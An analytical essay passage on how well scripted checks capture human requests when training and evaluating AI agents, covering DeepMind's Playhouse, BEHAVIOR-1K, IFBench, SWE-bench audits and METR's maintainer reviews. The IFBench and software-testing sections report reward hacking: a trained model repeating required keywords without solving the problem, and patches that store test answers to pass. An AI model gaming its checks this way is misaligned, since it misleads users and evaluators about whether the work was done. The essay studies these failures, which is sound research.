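is true of anything edible. But Ana asked for more than a purchase. A robot that takes the first packet it reaches hasn't used any judgement, even if a more thoughtful robot would have bought the same one. A program could check that the robot looked at the prices, the number of guests and the contents of the fridge. Whether it weighed them sensibly is an evaluative question, like whether a table is tidy.

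Suppose a robot carefully considers what to buy for Ana's dinner and chooses mackerel. Ana can't stand mackerel but has never said so. The robot has done what she asked if she told it to use its judgement, but not if she told it to buy what she would want.

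## Scripted rewards against human judgement in DeepMind's Playhouse

Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind researchers gave agents in a simulated house the sort of instructions people give each other, and scored the results with both scripts and human judges. They also trained one agent on scripted rewards and another on a learned reward model.

### Six scripted tests

The first version of the house was the Playroom of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, an L-shaped room that a program furnished differently for each game with shelves, beds, balls and teddy bears. Two people controlled robots that could walk, grab things and type messages. The setter received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked round the room and made up an instruction, which the solver had to carry out. Each game lasted at most two minutes. The researchers recorded 610,608 games, about two years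 of play, which yielded the 320,144 different instructions mentioned earlier.

They trained agents mainly to imitate the recordings. To test the agents cheaply, they wrote six scripted probe tasks, in which a program gives the instruction and checks the result:

| Probe | Instruction | What earns the point | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | "Go near the X" | Getting within a metre of X before a 30-second limit | 0.84 | 0.69 |
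| Lift | "Lift an X" | Lifting an X above one metre, without picking up anything else first | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Position | "Put an X near a Y" | Some X coming within a metre of some Y | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Colour | "What colour is the X?" | A first message that is on a list of allowed answers | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Exist | "Is there an X in the room?" | A first message with the right yes or no | 0.80 | 0.72 |
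| Count | "How many X are there in the room?" | A first message with the right number | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The rule for Position is almost the same as XLand's near(X, Y), including the one-metre threshold. People satisfied it only 65% of the time. Like the agents, they got no feedback on whether they had succeeded, and the 2020 paper's explanation is that their intuitions about when they had finished did not always match the programmed definition of success. Other people who watched recordings of ordinary games judged human solvers successful more than 90% of the time.

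The rules could easily produce such mismatches. Somebody who leaves a ball 1.2 metres from the bed may well consider it near the bed. Somebody who moves a teddy bear out of the way to reach the ball fails Lift for picking up the wrong object. If there are two balls and the solver answers "What colour is the ball?" with "Which one?", the episode scores zero because only the first message counts.

People presumably lost some points through clumsiness and inattention too, so the score of 0.65 doesn't mean that the script was wrong 35% of the time. Measuring how often it was wrong would require showing the same episodes to human raters and comparing each verdict with the script's. The raters would sometimes disagree with each other too. When several judged the same recording of a human solver, an individual verdict matched the majority's about 88% of the time.

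### Ranking agents and judging episodes

Despite these mismatches, the researchers found in 2020 that their measures generally agreed on which agents were better. Averaging the six probe scores for each agent gives this comparison:

| Solver | Average on the six probes | Success as judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, without vision | 20% | 2% |
| Imitation | 28% | 20% |
| Imitation, with extra training in matching words to images | 45% | 37% |
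| The same, plus a reward for behaviour that looks human | 52% | 47% |
| The same, plus practice on replayed human instructions | 57% | 57% |
| People | 80% | over 90% |

The agents rank in the same order in both columns. But the agent without vision did much better on the probes than in real games. It can earn points by guessing on Exist, where about half the right answers are "yes" and it scored 0.56, and on Count, where it scored 0.28, the same as the best agent.

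A measure can also rank agents well while being unreliable about single episodes. The researchers trained a network to predict human verdicts on instruction-following, and its estimates of each agent's success rate closely matched the human ones (R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). But on individual episodes by the best agent, its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on successes and on failures, was only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. A formula expresses a request only if it classifies every case correctly, so agreement about rankings is weak evidence that the scripts expressed anything people had asked for.

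*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* predicted that scripts would diverge further from human intuitions as tasks became more complex. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021) introduced more complex tasks in the Playhouse, which has several rooms and five-minute episodes. Nearly three years of recorded play contained 778,808 different instructions. One setter told the solver to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock, "or somewhere near it". The team considered it infeasible to program rewards for the Playhouse because the possible interactions were too numerous and unpredictable, and success was often ambiguous or subjective. Its new agent, which again learned by imitation, succeeded 75% of the time with people who weren't trying to make it fail.

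*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) then tested how well cheaper measures predicted the results of live evaluation, in which people give an agent instructions for five minutes and judge how it did. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the agents in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated:

| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
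|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.46 |
| Scripted probes | 0.64 |
| Human ratings of replayed scenarios | 0.81 |

Log probabilities measure the probability an agent assigns to the actions that people took in the recordings. They are a poor guide because players do nothing most of the time, so failing to predict the moment when a person grabs the cup barely lowers an agent's score. In a replayed scenario, the simulator recreates a recorded game up to the instruction or a little beyond, then the agent takes over and raters watch a video of what it does.

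The figure of 0.64 is compatible with the general agreement reported in 2020, because the earlier agents ranged from nearly helpless to fairly competent and almost any sensible test would rank them correctly. In the evaluation study, the probes became less informative once agents were reasonably good. The study also describes how hard the scripts were to write. For "lift", someone had to decide how high the object must go and whether that height should depend on the object. A check for "What are you looking at right now?" is hard to program at all.

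The comparison's reported significance levels correspond to only about 19 agents, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.81 could partly be chance. Live evaluation is also an imperfect standard, because people tended to give easier instructions to less competent agents.

Raters of the replayed scenarios made mistakes too. Average human players succeeded in only about 73% of these scenarios, although experts came close to 100%. When the team reviewed 100 of the human failures, it attributed 59 to the players, who often had not tried. It attributed 11 others to plain mistakes by raters, 15 to ambiguous answers, and 15 to raters being too strict.

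Some strict raters rejected a row of objects because some of them, such as potted plants, were lying on their sides. The team counts this as an error, but somebody who asks for a row of potted plants probably wants them upright. The raters may have been applying a condition that the setter hadn't thought to mention. A script that only checked whether the plants were in line would have accepted the row.

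### Learning a reward from marks on a recording

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the team replaced scripts with a reward model trained on the 5.1 million marks of progress or error. Raters watched recordings from the solver's point of view and placed about 14 marks in each five-minute episode.

The team had raters compare moments within one episode because comparing two episodes is awkward. One might show an agent counting candles in the pantry and another an agent building a tower in the living room. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the model's utility U, which rises with progress and falls with mistakes:

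rₜ = U(history up to t + 1) − U(history up to t)

The undiscounted sum of these rewards over an episode equals the final utility minus the initial utility. If U rises by 2 when the agent picks up the right cup and falls by 2 when it drops the cup, the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. Because U depends on the whole history, it can in principle reward "touch the blue floor first, then pick up the purple sphere", which a Markov reward on XLand's states could not.

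Raters in the reward-model study had instructions on what to mark, but they did much of the interpretation themselves. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", they were to mark progress when the solver picked up the duck, entered the bedroom and placed the duck on the shelf, and an error if it knocked over other objects, which the instruction doesn't mention. If a setter said "Put the ball in the box" and the solver asked "The white or the red one?", that counted as progress. On the Colour probe, such a question would have ended the episode with a score of zero.

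The team also created examples of failure. In about a third of cases, it replaced the instruction or the solver's words in a recording with those from another, so that what the solver did or said no longer fitted the instruction. Without these examples, a network might learn to reward purposeful-looking behaviour whatever the setter had asked for.

The team began training with an agent that had learned by imitation. They then recreated the room from a recorded game, replayed everything the human setter had done, and let the agent act as solver while the reward model scored it. The replayed setter couldn't respond to the agent, so the agent could ask which ball the setter meant but never get a useful answer.

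The resulting agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions, which the paper reports as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another. This implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. For a harder test, the team took 162 scenarios from games in which it had told people to challenge the agent. Raters judged 1,620 recordings of each agent, ten per scenario. They rated the new agent significantly better than agents that had learned only by imitation, including one more than twice its size.

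Further rounds of feedback also helped, at least with building towers. The team asked people to request towers, collected new marks, retrained the reward model and then the agent, and repeated the cycle. DeepMind reports that the imitation agent succeeded 28% of the time, the agent after one round 57%, and the agent after two rounds 72%, compared with 61% for people.

The marks limit what the model can learn in two ways. Raters judge what they see at the time, so they may mark a step as an error when it is needed later, such as taking everything off a shelf in order to tidy it. The paper warns that this could produce short-sighted agents. The raters also saw the setter's words but could not ask what she had wanted, so the model learned how bystanders judge whether a request has been fulfilled, which can differ from how the requester judges it. In the live tests, the setters themselves decided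 whether the agent had succeeded, and the high success rate suggests that the difference was small for most of these requests.

### The agent trained on scripted rewards

The researchers also trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the six probes, with the scripts supplying the reward. It did well on the probes, but raters gave it poor scores on the 162 scenarios. The paper's text gives no numbers for either result. The paper says that such agents "struggle when interacting with humans", but it cites the replayed scenarios as evidence and reports no live test of this agent.

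Training on the learned reward, by contrast, improved performance on the scripted probes. The agent trained on human marks beat the imitation agent on all six probes and roughly doubled its success rate on Position, although it never received a reward from them.

The two agents differed in more than the source of their rewards, so this is weaker evidence against scripted rewards than it looks. One agent practised on instructions replayed from human games, while the other practised on instructions generated from six templates. With a hundred names for objects, the templates produce only 10,400 instructions, of which 9,900 have the form "Put an X near a Y". XLand's grammar, by comparison, has more than 10¹⁸ short goals.

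The scenarios covered a much wider range of requests than the templates. Nearly a quarter of the scenarios ask for a row, a tower or a shape such as a triangle. An agent that has never practised building towers will probably fail to build one, whether or not a formula could define "tower". The wording was also less predictable. For example, "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object" uses a relation close to the one in the Position probe, but the agent has to work out which objects the setter means. The paper's explanation is that the agent failed "presumably because" it couldn't generalise to this variety, which leaves open whether a formula could have expressed the requests.

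Many of the requests look fairly easy to express. For "Arrange four tissues in a row", a program can measure how far the tissues lie from a straight line, though somebody has to choose a threshold and decide whether the tissues may touch. "Place olive pillow on sofa" needs a predicate for one thing resting on another. Other requests are odd for reasons that have little to do with formal languages. One setter told the solver to eat two fruits, but the Playhouse robot has no action for eating, so the raters had to decide what would count.

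None of the 162 instructions contains an evaluative word such as "tidy" or "fair". We therefore can't infer from the scripted agent's failure whether formulas can express such words, or from the other agent's success on the same scenarios that a reward model can judge them. People could have used such words in the live tests, but nearly all of the prompts the paper lists are about lifting, moving, counting, comparing or describing objects.

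### Separating coverage from expressibility

To find out whether scripted rewards fail because they cover too little or because they define success wrongly, one could train three copies of the same imitation agent for the same length of time:

| Agent | Instructions it practises on | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | The six templates | Scripts |
| B | Human instructions about rows, towers, placing and lifting | A formula for each instruction |
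| C | The same human instructions as B | A learned reward model |

Raters who didn't know which agent was which would then judge all three on new human instructions. If B did as well as C and both beat A, the narrow range of practice would explain the scripted agent's failure. If B did worse than C even on the kinds of request it had practised, the formulas would probably be missing something people care about. The programmers could try to add it and rerun the test. If several rounds didn't close the gap, that would be some evidence that those requests are hard to formalise.

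For a fair comparison, B and C would have to receive their rewards at the same moments. A formula usually gives a reward only when the tower is standing, whereas the learned model also rewards picking up the first block, which makes learning easier. C could instead receive the whole change in utility at the end of the episode.

Researchers could also test expressibility directly, without training new agents, by running the formulas on recordings that people have already judged and counting how often the formula and the person disagree. This would work best if the person who gave the instruction also judged the result. The recordings should include some of agents trained on the formula, since these agents are the most likely to have found outcomes that satisfy the formula but not people.

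### SIMA and SIMA 2

DeepMind later used both scripts and human judgement to evaluate its agents for video games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (SIMA Team, 2024) describes SIMA, an agent that follows short typed instructions in several commercial games and research environments, including the Playhouse. SIMA learned by imitating people, so it needed no reward for training, but the team still had to decide when it had succeeded. In the research environments, a program could check the state of the simulator. Some commercial games display a message when a player collects a resource or completes a task, so a program could read the text on the screen. For everything else, people who knew the game watched recordings and judged whether SIMA had succeeded.

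The game's designers wrote the tests behind the on-screen messages for their own purposes. These tests make good predicates for requests such as "collect wood", where the game's criterion matches what the speaker means. They are less useful for "build a nice house", because the game has a test for whether a wall is finished but none for whether anyone likes it.

SIMA 2 (2025) is built on Gemini, DeepMind's general-purpose language model. It can practise in a new game without human demonstrations, with Gemini proposing tasks and estimating how well the agent has done them. The reward again comes from a learned model, but this one learned mostly from general data such as text and images instead of from marks on recordings of the game. Nobody has to write a formula for each task or collect millions of marks for each new world. But the agent learns to do what Gemini scores highly, and only the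 people who give the instructions can confirm that this is what they wanted.

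## People's own goals written as formal checks

DeepMind's researchers wrote the six Playhouse probes themselves, knowing what a program could check. A fairer test of formal languages is to let other people set the goals and then try to write checks for them. Researchers have tried this with household chores, invented games, instructions to chatbots and software repairs, and they wrote checks for more of these goals than the arguments about "kind" and "tidy" might suggest. But they also dropped some goals and altered others, and the people who decided whether a check matched a goal were often not the people who had set it.

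### Chores for a robot

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a set of test tasks for robots, to reflect what people want robots to do. They collected 540 activities from surveys of how people spend their time, added titles of articles on the how-to website WikiHow, and removed everything that their simulator or goal language couldn't handle, which left 2,090 activities. They then asked 1,461 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they wanted a robot to do each activity for them. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top, and playing games near the bottom. The final thousand consists of the 909 activities that people wanted most and 91 from *BEHAVIOR* (2021), an earlier set of a hundred that researchers had picked from the American Time Use Survey.

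The goal language is a form of predicate logic, with AND, OR, NOT, "every" and "some", and it covers nearly 3,000 kinds of object. A goal for serving dinner might be

cooked(chicken) AND for some x, (plate(x) AND on_top(chicken, x)).

The simulator counts food as *cooked* once it has reached a set temperature, 74°C for a chicken leg and 58°C for a squash. Most cooks would call a squash raw at 58°C, but a programmer can correct that by changing one number. Some processes are too hard to simulate, so a rule supplies the result, as in XLand 2.0. One of the simulator's rules turns strawberries, ice, lemon juice and agave syrup in a running blender into a smoothie.

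People with no special training wrote the goals in a visual editor, one goal per activity. Five experienced data labellers later rated a sample of the definitions for reasonableness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving an average of 4.98.

That score is high, but a definition can reasonably describe one way to do something and still exclude other good ways. The thousand activities include "tidy your garden", "buy a good avocado" and "make the workplace exciting". A goal in this language can only mention objects and their states, so whoever defined "make the workplace exciting" had to choose something like balloons above the desks. A rater may well find that reasonable. To learn whether the formula expresses anybody's request, one would have to show the people who work there several versions of the office and compare their judgments with the formula's results.

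The activities that Li and colleagues removed before the survey fall into these groups:

| Reason for removal | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics or chemistry that the simulator lacks | Steaming clothes, making soap |
| Creating or consuming media | Reading a book |
| Takes more than a day | Drying seeds overnight |
| Needs senses other than sight | Sweetening food |
| Arrangement too fine-grained for the goal language | Setting up a nativity scene |
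| Depends on a brand | Spraying Windex |
| Involves other people or live animals | Asking for a raise |

The goal language is given as a reason only for removing the nativity scene, where it presumably matters which way the shepherds face. More spatial predicates would help with that. Most of the other removals are due to the simulator. But excluding everything that involves people or animals removed feeding a baby, walking a dog and making a guest feel welcome, so the benchmark can't show how well formulas express requests about what others need or feel. Li and colleagues note that elderly and disabled people are among those most often expected to benefit from robots, and some of the help they want is surely of this kind.

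The researchers also changed what some goals meant. In the earlier benchmark, opening a window a crack changed it from "not open" to "open". The new version has separate predicates for *open* and *closed*, and a window that is slightly ajar is neither. When somebody writes NOT open(window), the software replaces it with closed(window). This is similar to having separate thresholds for requesting and forbidding "near". But a person who writes NOT filled(bath), because she doesn't want it to overflow when she gets in, will get the goal empty(bath). Li and colleagues call the assumption behind these replacements strong but generally safe.

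Each goal is also limited to one body of any given liquid, because particles from two bottles of orange juice might mix and the program could then no longer distinguish them. So a goal cannot require one glass of cold juice and one of warm juice.

### Invented games

Goals that people invent for themselves can be eccentric and still easy to formalise. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. The formula "For every space x, EVENTUALLY parked(x)" expresses his goal exactly.

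To collect more such goals, the researchers let people explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and asked each person to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The players described their games in their own words and could test and revise them. The researchers then translated the descriptions into programs by hand.

Their language can express sequences and counts, which XLand's can't. In simplified notation, the rule for throwing a ball into a bin has three stages:

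1. At one moment: hold(me, ball)
2. At every moment until stage 3: in_motion(ball) AND NOT hold(me, ball)
3. At one moment: in(ball, bin) AND NOT in_motion(ball)

A separate scoring section counts how often this sequence occurs and calculates the score from that count. One player's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The player had thought of these exceptions in advance, and the language could express them.

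Davidson and colleagues translated 98 games, or 92% of the 106 distinct games that followed the instructions. They excluded eight games that broke the instructions, six duplicates, six that were unclear or underspecified, and two that were too complicated, such as one that referred to the simulator's controls. They also say they excluded players whose games needed "too much subjectivity or interpretation", but give no examples.

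The rate is high partly because the researchers started from an existing language for planning problems and extended it whenever a game contained something it couldn't express. This is a good way to design a language, but it only shows that a language can be made to fit 98 known games. Testing whether the finished language would fit new ones would require freezing the grammar, collecting more games and counting those it couldn't express. Half of the 126 patterns of expression the researchers identified occur only once, so new players would probably bring new patterns, though many of these might need no new vocabulary.

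To check the translations, the researchers ran the programs over recordings of the players. Of the 98 players, 86 satisfied at least one part of the program for their own game, and 56 satisfied every part. These figures are hard to interpret because a player who throws a ball at the bin and misses ought to fail, and a program that awarded points too generously would do well on this test. The researchers did not show the players recordings of throws and ask which ones should score, which would have compared the programs' scoring with the players' own judgments.

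Davidson and colleagues name two sorts of goal that would be hard for their approach to handle. Some goals, such as "I want to do well in school", have no obvious translation into a program. Others are ambiguous: different listeners may understand the same description differently, so there may be no single correct program for it. The researchers suggest translating such goals into several possible programs and giving each a probability. A robot could then aim for an outcome that satisfies most of the likely interpretations, although somebody has to supply the probabilities.

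They also argue that asking for a scoring system was not very restrictive, because one can score any goal by rewarding its achievement. But as with the predicate *satisfied*, someone first has to determine whether the goal has been achieved.

### Instructions to chatbots

When people ask a chatbot to write something, they often add conditions that a few lines of code can check, such as a maximum length or a word that has to appear. The popular benchmark IFEval has 25 templates for such conditions, and even small language models now score above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models had learned these 25 templates and not much else, so they built a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new ones. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French.

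Some of the new conditions came from chatbot users, who told the researchers what they had tried. The researchers wrote others to test particular skills, and kept only those they could easily pair with a checking function. They added these conditions to 300 requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Leading models at the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

These checks match what the words mean about as closely as any formula does, since nobody will argue about whether "interview" occurs five times. Even so, the benchmark has both strict and loose scoring. Loose scoring ignores the first and last lines and some formatting, so that a friendly opening remark doesn't fail a response that otherwise follows the instructions. A user who will paste the text straight into a form would want strict scoring.

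Pyatkin and colleagues then trained a model by reinforcement learning, with the checks supplying the reward. In training they used the 25 templates from IFEval and 29 further ones, but none from IFBench. The last column of the table is a general measure of how good a model's responses are, based on ordinary requests that mostly have no such conditions attached:

| | IFEval (used in training) | IFBench (not used) | AlpacaEval 2 (general quality) |
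|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on the checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on the checks and a learned reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training on one set of formulas helped considerably with others, which is encouraging for scripted rewards. But general quality, measured on AlpacaEval 2, fell by more than a third. Most AlpacaEval 2 requests have no formal conditions, so the training itself had made the model worse at ordinary requests. Conditions can also make a good answer harder to write. For example, the best one-sentence summary of an article is unlikely to use words that begin with A, B, C and so on.

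In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how much a flower shop should cut its price to maximize profit. The user also requires the answer to have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, and include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model's response repeats these words over and over in bold and doesn't solve the problem.

The user asked for a solution that met the conditions, but the reward covered only the conditions. In this case a programmer could have added the missing part. With x as the price cut in yuan, the shop's daily profit is

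(40 − x)(20 + 25x),

which is highest at x = 19.6, where it comes to 10,404 yuan. A program could look for those two numbers. The failure is therefore no evidence that a formula couldn't express this request, only that nobody had written the whole formula. It would be much harder to add the missing part for another of the paper's examples, a recipe for tiramisu that never uses the same word twice, because no short piece of code can tell whether a recipe is any good.

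The researchers added a learned reward model to judge what the checks leave out. Suppose a response scores 1 point for passing the checks. It gains another point if the learned model rates it above a threshold and loses 0.5 if not. A good answer that passes the checks scores 2, a string of keywords that passes scores 0.5, and a response that fails scores 0, however good it is. Adding the model restored most of the lost quality but gave up most of the improvement on IFBench. A string of keywords still scores higher than an excellent answer that is one word too short, and few users would rank them that way.

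### Tests for software

Programmers have long written formal checks for their own requests. A software test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. A collection of tests works like a long AND, which is true only if every test passes. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to check solutions to 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem has an "issue", in which somebody reports a fault or asks for a feature, and tests from the change that resolved it. A language model gets the issue and the code, but not the tests, and has to write a patch.

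Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 of the remaining 500, which one of the company's models had often failed to solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the 138 were chosen for being hard, but the roughly 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. Epoch AI's page tracking models' results, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

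In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one issue asked that a drawing tool show the types of variables, with output "something like" *a : String*. The tests import a function called get_annotation from the original patch, so a patch that does everything the person asked but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered requests that were missing from the problem description. One original patch fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests check all three, but the benchmark's description mentions only one.

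These tests are badly written and could be replaced with better ones. A test for the drawing tool could run it and check the drawing, but its author would still have to decide how much variation "something like" allows. *a : str* would presumably be acceptable, since *str* is Python's own name for the type, but the issue doesn't specify whether the type name alone would be enough.

OpenAI's audit also found that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. One problem requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes, so the test was rewarding the model's memory.

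OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers found that some tests were too strict and others checked too little, so that an incomplete patch could pass. Engineers considered checking too little the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI attributes the problem partly to programmers writing such tests to confirm one particular change, not to set a standard for every possible solution.

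Careful authors could reduce this fault as well, but a finite set of tests can try only a finite set of inputs. A patch that simply stores the right answers for those inputs gets the same result as a correct patch on every test, so by the indistinguishability test no combination of the results can separate them. Programmers can avoid this problem by proving mathematically that a program behaves correctly for every input. The limit therefore applies to testing, not to formal languages in general, although a proof requires someone to first state formally what "correctly" means.

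### What a maintainer would accept

A patch that works correctly may still not be good enough to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by language models, of which 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from people.

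Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. METR uses this rate as a baseline, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, the test pass rate was on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: some didn't solve the problem, some solved it but broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. People who request a fix assume, without saying so, that other code will keep working. More and better tests could catch many failures of the first two kinds.

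Poor style is harder to classify. The person who reported the fault may never look at the code and would be happy with a clumsy patch that works, but the maintainer has to work with the code for years. Passing such a patch may have been correct if the request is the reporter's, but it was wrong if the request is the maintainer's. Programs called linters can enforce some of what maintainers want, such as layout rules, but whether code is needlessly complicated is an evaluative question. METR's reviewers had to work without linters.

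The 68% is also a reason for caution about the human verdicts, because the projects had accepted all of those patches and these maintainers would have sent about a third of them back. No fixed check can agree with both decisions. METR's adjustment allows for this on average, but doesn't show which individual rejections came from the reviewer's taste. METR also points out that the models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their patches after a review. It adds that the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better.

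METR's and OpenAI's findings on how often tests reject good work can both be true, though they seem to conflict. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue out of 27. OpenAI found faulty tests in more than half of the problems it audited. A test that would reject some correct patches may still have correctly rejected the ones METR reviewed. METR's sample was also small and covered only three of the 12 projects.

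### When a language model writes or applies the check

Writing checks by hand takes skilled people a long time. Davidson and colleagues did the translation themselves, but suggest that language models could take it over. If a model turns "two statements to every question" into a short program that runs on its own, the reward is scripted just as it would be if a person had written the program, and the program can be wrong in the same ways.

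Language models can help find such mistakes. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents that could run the tests and read the code marked 200 tasks as broken, with a researcher making the final judgement, while the engineers marked 249. The agents noticed tests that checked too little less often, reporting them in 4.1% of tasks compared with the engineers' 9.4%. This may be the hardest fault to find, because the reviewer has to think of a bad patch that nobody has written yet.

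It is a different matter when a language model applies the check. A rubric is a list of criteria of the sort that teachers use to mark essays, and a language model can score a response on each of them. Pyatkin and colleagues mention InFoBench, a benchmark that splits instructions into simple criteria and has a language model rate each one. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to write to her sister that she can't come to the wedding, and the rubric is:

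- The letter has fewer than 150 words.
- It mentions the date of the wedding.
- The tone is kind.

Code can count the letter's words and search for the date, but a language model has to judge whether the tone is kind. The criterion and the rule for adding up the scores are written in advance, while the model's verdict depends on what it learned from human writing and human judgements. So the rubric is a formula in which *kind* is an atomic predicate evaluated by a learned model.

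Changing the model can therefore change the reward even if the rubric stays the same. *VerIF* (2025) describes training on conditions of five types (length, keywords, format, content and style), with both code and a language model doing the checking. These are the scores of the trained models:

| How the conditions were checked in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Code and a language model (QwQ-32B) | 84.5 | 72.0 |
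| Code and a different language model (Qwen2.5-72B) | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| Without the language model | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Replacing the judge while keeping the conditions the same lowered the IFEval score by nearly eight points. Removing the judge lowered the score on CFBench, another test of how well models follow instructions, by 13 points. Removing the code checks instead made little difference on CFBench but lowered the IFEval score by three to eight points, depending on the variant. So each kind of check seems to contribute something the other doesn't. The table compares the trained models, not the judges' individual verdicts, so it can't show which judge was closer to what people think.

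A rubric is still more informative than the predicate *satisfied* alone. Ana can read it, object to the word limit, or add that the letter should be warm without being gushing. She can't do that with a single score from a learned reward model. But a rubric, like any list of conditions, may be incomplete. A letter could meet all three criteria and still include something Ana might not want, such as an affectionate joke about her sister's first husband.

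### How goals get into a collection

A thousand formalised chores don't show that most of what people want from robots can be formalised. Of a thousand requests, perhaps 400 have a working check, or perhaps only 40. If researchers keep only those, every goal in the finished collection has a formula in both cases, so the collection alone can't show which case is real.

All of these collections have a filter of this kind. Li and colleagues removed unsuitable activities before anyone could vote for them. Pyatkin and colleagues kept conditions that were easy to check. SWE-bench contains only issues whose solution came with tests, and few people write tests for requests like "make the error messages friendlier". Davidson and colleagues' 92% is the closest figure to a success rate, but the people it covers had been told to invent something with a score.

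One could estimate the share of ordinary requests that can be written as checks by drawing a random sample from the records of real conversations that IFBench used for its prompts, having programmers try to write a check for each request, and counting the failures. The people who made the requests, or others like them, would then have to judge some responses to see whether the checks matched their judgments. Pyatkin and colleagues say that many of the conditions people give chatbots have no easily verifiable answer, but they don't give a proportion. Any figure would also depend on how one treats partly checkable requests, such as "Write me a funny poem of twelve lines", where code can check only the line count.

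However, not all the filters favour formal languages, because some of the goals that researchers removed would have been easy to express. Spraying Windex would only need a predicate for brands, and asked(me, boss, raise) expresses asking for a raise well. Li and colleagues had to leave out asking for a raise because their simulator contains nobody to ask.
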